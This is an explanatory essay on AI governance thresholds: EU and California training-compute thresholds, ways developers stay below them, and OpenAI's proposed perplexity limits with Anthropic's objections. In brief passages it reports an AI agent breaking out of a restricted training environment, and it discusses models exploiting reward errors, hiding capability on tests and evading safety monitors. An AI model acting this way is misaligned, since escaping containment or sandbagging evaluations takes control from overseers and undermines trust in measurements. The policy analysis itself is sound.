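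California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 computing operations used in training. A company that has trained a model with more than that must report critical safety incidents, and if its revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish a safety framework.

The EU chose its figure while governments were still arguing about whether to regulate these models. The European Parliament wanted binding rules, but in November 2023 France, Germany and Italy called for self-regulation through codes of conduct, partly out of concern for young European companies such as Mistral. A month later, negotiators agreed on light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission said this threshold captured the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. No European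 company was known to have trained a model with that much computation. The threshold therefore separated the leaders of late 2023 from other developers, although nobody had shown that danger begins at that level.

California's figure came from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as "pragmatic compromises" between what deserves scrutiny and what regulators can measure.

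*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends this compromise. Models trained with more compute usually predict text better and tend to be more capable at other tasks. A developer can estimate the compute before training starts, and the company renting out the chips can confirm it without learning trade secrets. Compute is also expensive, so the threshold mostly spares small firms. Using less compute to stay below the threshold generally produces a weaker model, which is roughly what the regulator wanted. Heim and Koessler would still use compute only as a first filter. Tests of the model itself would then determine what precautions it needs.

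### Staying below the threshold

Developers can also stay below a threshold without giving up much capability. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four ways to do this: refining a finished model, using an existing model to help train a new one, enlarging a small model instead of starting afresh, and letting the model do more computing each time it answers. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing an existing model can cut training compute to as little as about a tenth. A model that would have needed 5 × 10^25 operations might then need only 5 × 10^24, half the EU's threshold.

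Training compute can become a less reliable measure of a model's capability even if nobody games it, because researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train models. If the compute needed for a given level of capability halves every year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need a quarter of that in two years. The Commission can change its threshold in response, and it can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. California officials will recommend updates from 2027, but legislators would have to adopt them.

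People can also disagree about which compute to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, the first and traditionally the largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. They point out that later refinement usually took about 1 per cent as much compute. But they also cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can raise a model's performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would. The preamble to the EU law includes later stages in the total. The case for excluding them has weakened as developers have expanded reinforcement learning, which is one of those stages.

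In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations (Kaplan, 2026). This showed how far the link between compute and capability had shifted. Those models fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, so Anthropic doesn't legally have to publish the report required for a new frontier model when it releases them. The company still has duties under the law if it has trained even one larger model. Any of the smaller models that used more than 10^25 operations still come under the EU's presumption.

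The disclosure also matters for proposed treaties that would monitor large clusters of chips. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) worries that unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough to train dangerous models. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replies that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require, and that the largest Claude models may well have used more than 10^26 operations.

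### Perplexity as a limit

OpenAI's suggested yardstick measures the result of pretraining instead of the computing that went into it. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

A model that gives each correct next token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. It would also score 4 if it gave half the correct tokens a probability of 1/2 and the other half 1/8. A perfect predictor would score 1. Developers usually quote the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 1.39 for a perplexity of 4.

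In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, supports the measure by arguing that pretraining produces most of a model's intelligence and that other techniques mostly harness it. On this view, surprising new abilities mainly appear as prediction improves, whether people or AI systems do the research. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, or a perplexity of about 2, and expects current methods of checking models to become less reliable.

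Pachocki therefore proposed that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity "and other measurements". They would not cross it until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as finding a successor to reading models' written reasoning. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models as a first step, although this helped competitors judge its progress.

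On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a broader plan in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how far superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may exceed people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

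OpenAI wants shared rules mainly because a cautious company can fall behind if it stops alone. In September, when an AI agent broke out of a restricted training environment, the company temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, and it said it lost ground to competitors as a result. A common limit would reduce that disadvantage, much as Weitzman hoped a common carbon price would reduce free-riding. But the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, the body that would check compliance or the penalty for crossing the limit.

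Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute because it reflects better training methods as well as more chips. If a developer finds a way to train an equally good predictor with a third of the compute, perplexity stays the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a supporter who thinks this makes perplexity a much better basis for pacing AI development, though perhaps not exactly the right one.

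The measure would have to be precise. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.70 to 0.68 would take 11 months at the old rate but seven weeks at the new one. A small change in how a company measures loss could change the result as much as months of development. OpenAI measured its models on a small amount of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the acceleration may be an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

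### Anthropic's objections

Kaplan supports sharing loss figures and published Anthropic's, but sees problems with using them as a limit. First, loss leaves out much of what makes a model capable. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models on Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
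|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, a more capable model that owed much of its strength to reinforcement learning. Kaplan concludes that a low loss implies at least a certain level of capability, but that a higher loss doesn't rule out a very capable model. A low loss could therefore still serve as a warning, but a company couldn't show that its model was safe by keeping the loss above the limit.

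These figures come from a period when OpenAI's pretraining had improved little, so they may understate how much pretraining contributes now that loss is falling quickly. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much progress a cap would leave untouched. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity has risen about 52 per cent as fast as capability at the frontier, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. That would be a large effect, but companies would probably respond by putting more effort into improvements the cap didn't cover.

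Kaplan's second objection is that loss is easy to game. Developers normally want a low loss, which takes skill. Under a limit they would want it to look high, and they could make a model slightly worse at predicting the test text without losing much useful ability. David Manheim, whose advice on designing metrics appeared earlier, agrees that deliberately raising a model's loss would be simple but thinks loss is harder to game than most of the alternatives.

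*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Manheim, 2026) raises a separate problem of definition. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their average losses per token are 1.2 and 0.8. The second model would look much closer to a limit despite predicting the passage no better.

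OpenAI employees replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment wasn't hard. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would correct this example. Manheim complained that a good-faith proposal shouldn't leave rivals to explain why they need the correction. Companies would also have to measure loss on the same text, because each now uses its own.

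The third objection concerns what developers would do instead of pretraining. Kaplan expects a cap to push them towards smaller pretrained models and more reinforcement learning, which could be less safe because it can teach a model to exploit errors in its rewards. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes Anthropic's related worry that developers could spend a pause finding better training methods and then improve their models very quickly once the limit rose.

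Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" could also cover reinforcement learning, so Kaplan's objections are strongest against a limit on perplexity alone. But OpenAI hasn't specified these measurements, so developers can't yet judge how well they would work.

### Bargaining over the definition

Neither compute nor perplexity measures whether people can control a model. Two models with the same compute and perplexity may differ in how easily their developers can correct and monitor them, and in how easily thieves could steal them. OpenAI's plan deals with part of this by requiring better monitoring before developers pass a limit. But developers could then bargain over the monitoring milestone too, and weaken it while leaving the perplexity figure unchanged.

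If a compute threshold counted only pretraining, companies that rely heavily on reinforcement learning would gain. Companies that adapt other developers' models would want their adaptations left out. The European Commission's guidelines already make such a company responsible for a new model only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos had recommended that American rules count refinement once it exceeded 15 per cent.

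A perplexity limit would cap pretraining, so a company that is strong in reinforcement learning would have less to lose from it. A company with an unreleased model already past the proposed limit might ask for an exemption for existing models. Anthropic has an interest in avoiding a per-token limit, because its models would look closer to the limit than OpenAI's. But Kaplan's best evidence comes from OpenAI's models and doesn't depend on how Anthropic counts tokens.

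Regulators could check a compute threshold by testing a sample of models just below it. If those models matched the abilities of models above it, the threshold would be too high or its definition too narrow. Chip owners' records could show whether a developer had left part of its training out of its reported total. If the limit were on perplexity, outside evaluators could choose the test text, keep it secret and score every model per character. They could then test what the finished models can do. If capability kept rising while perplexity stayed the same, developers would be making progress by other means.

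Kaplan proposes three further measures: a score for capability after all training, direct tests of whether models can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. As with perplexity, a developer facing a limit has a reason to make its model look weak on the first two. Pachocki expects models to become better at recognising tests, so a low score may not reflect what a model can do.

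The third measure may be harder to understate, because a company has a commercial reason to use its best model for its own research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of that work AI performs and says the company plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations verify such figures. An evaluator with access to internal records could compare a model's modest test scores with the work its developer trusts it to do.
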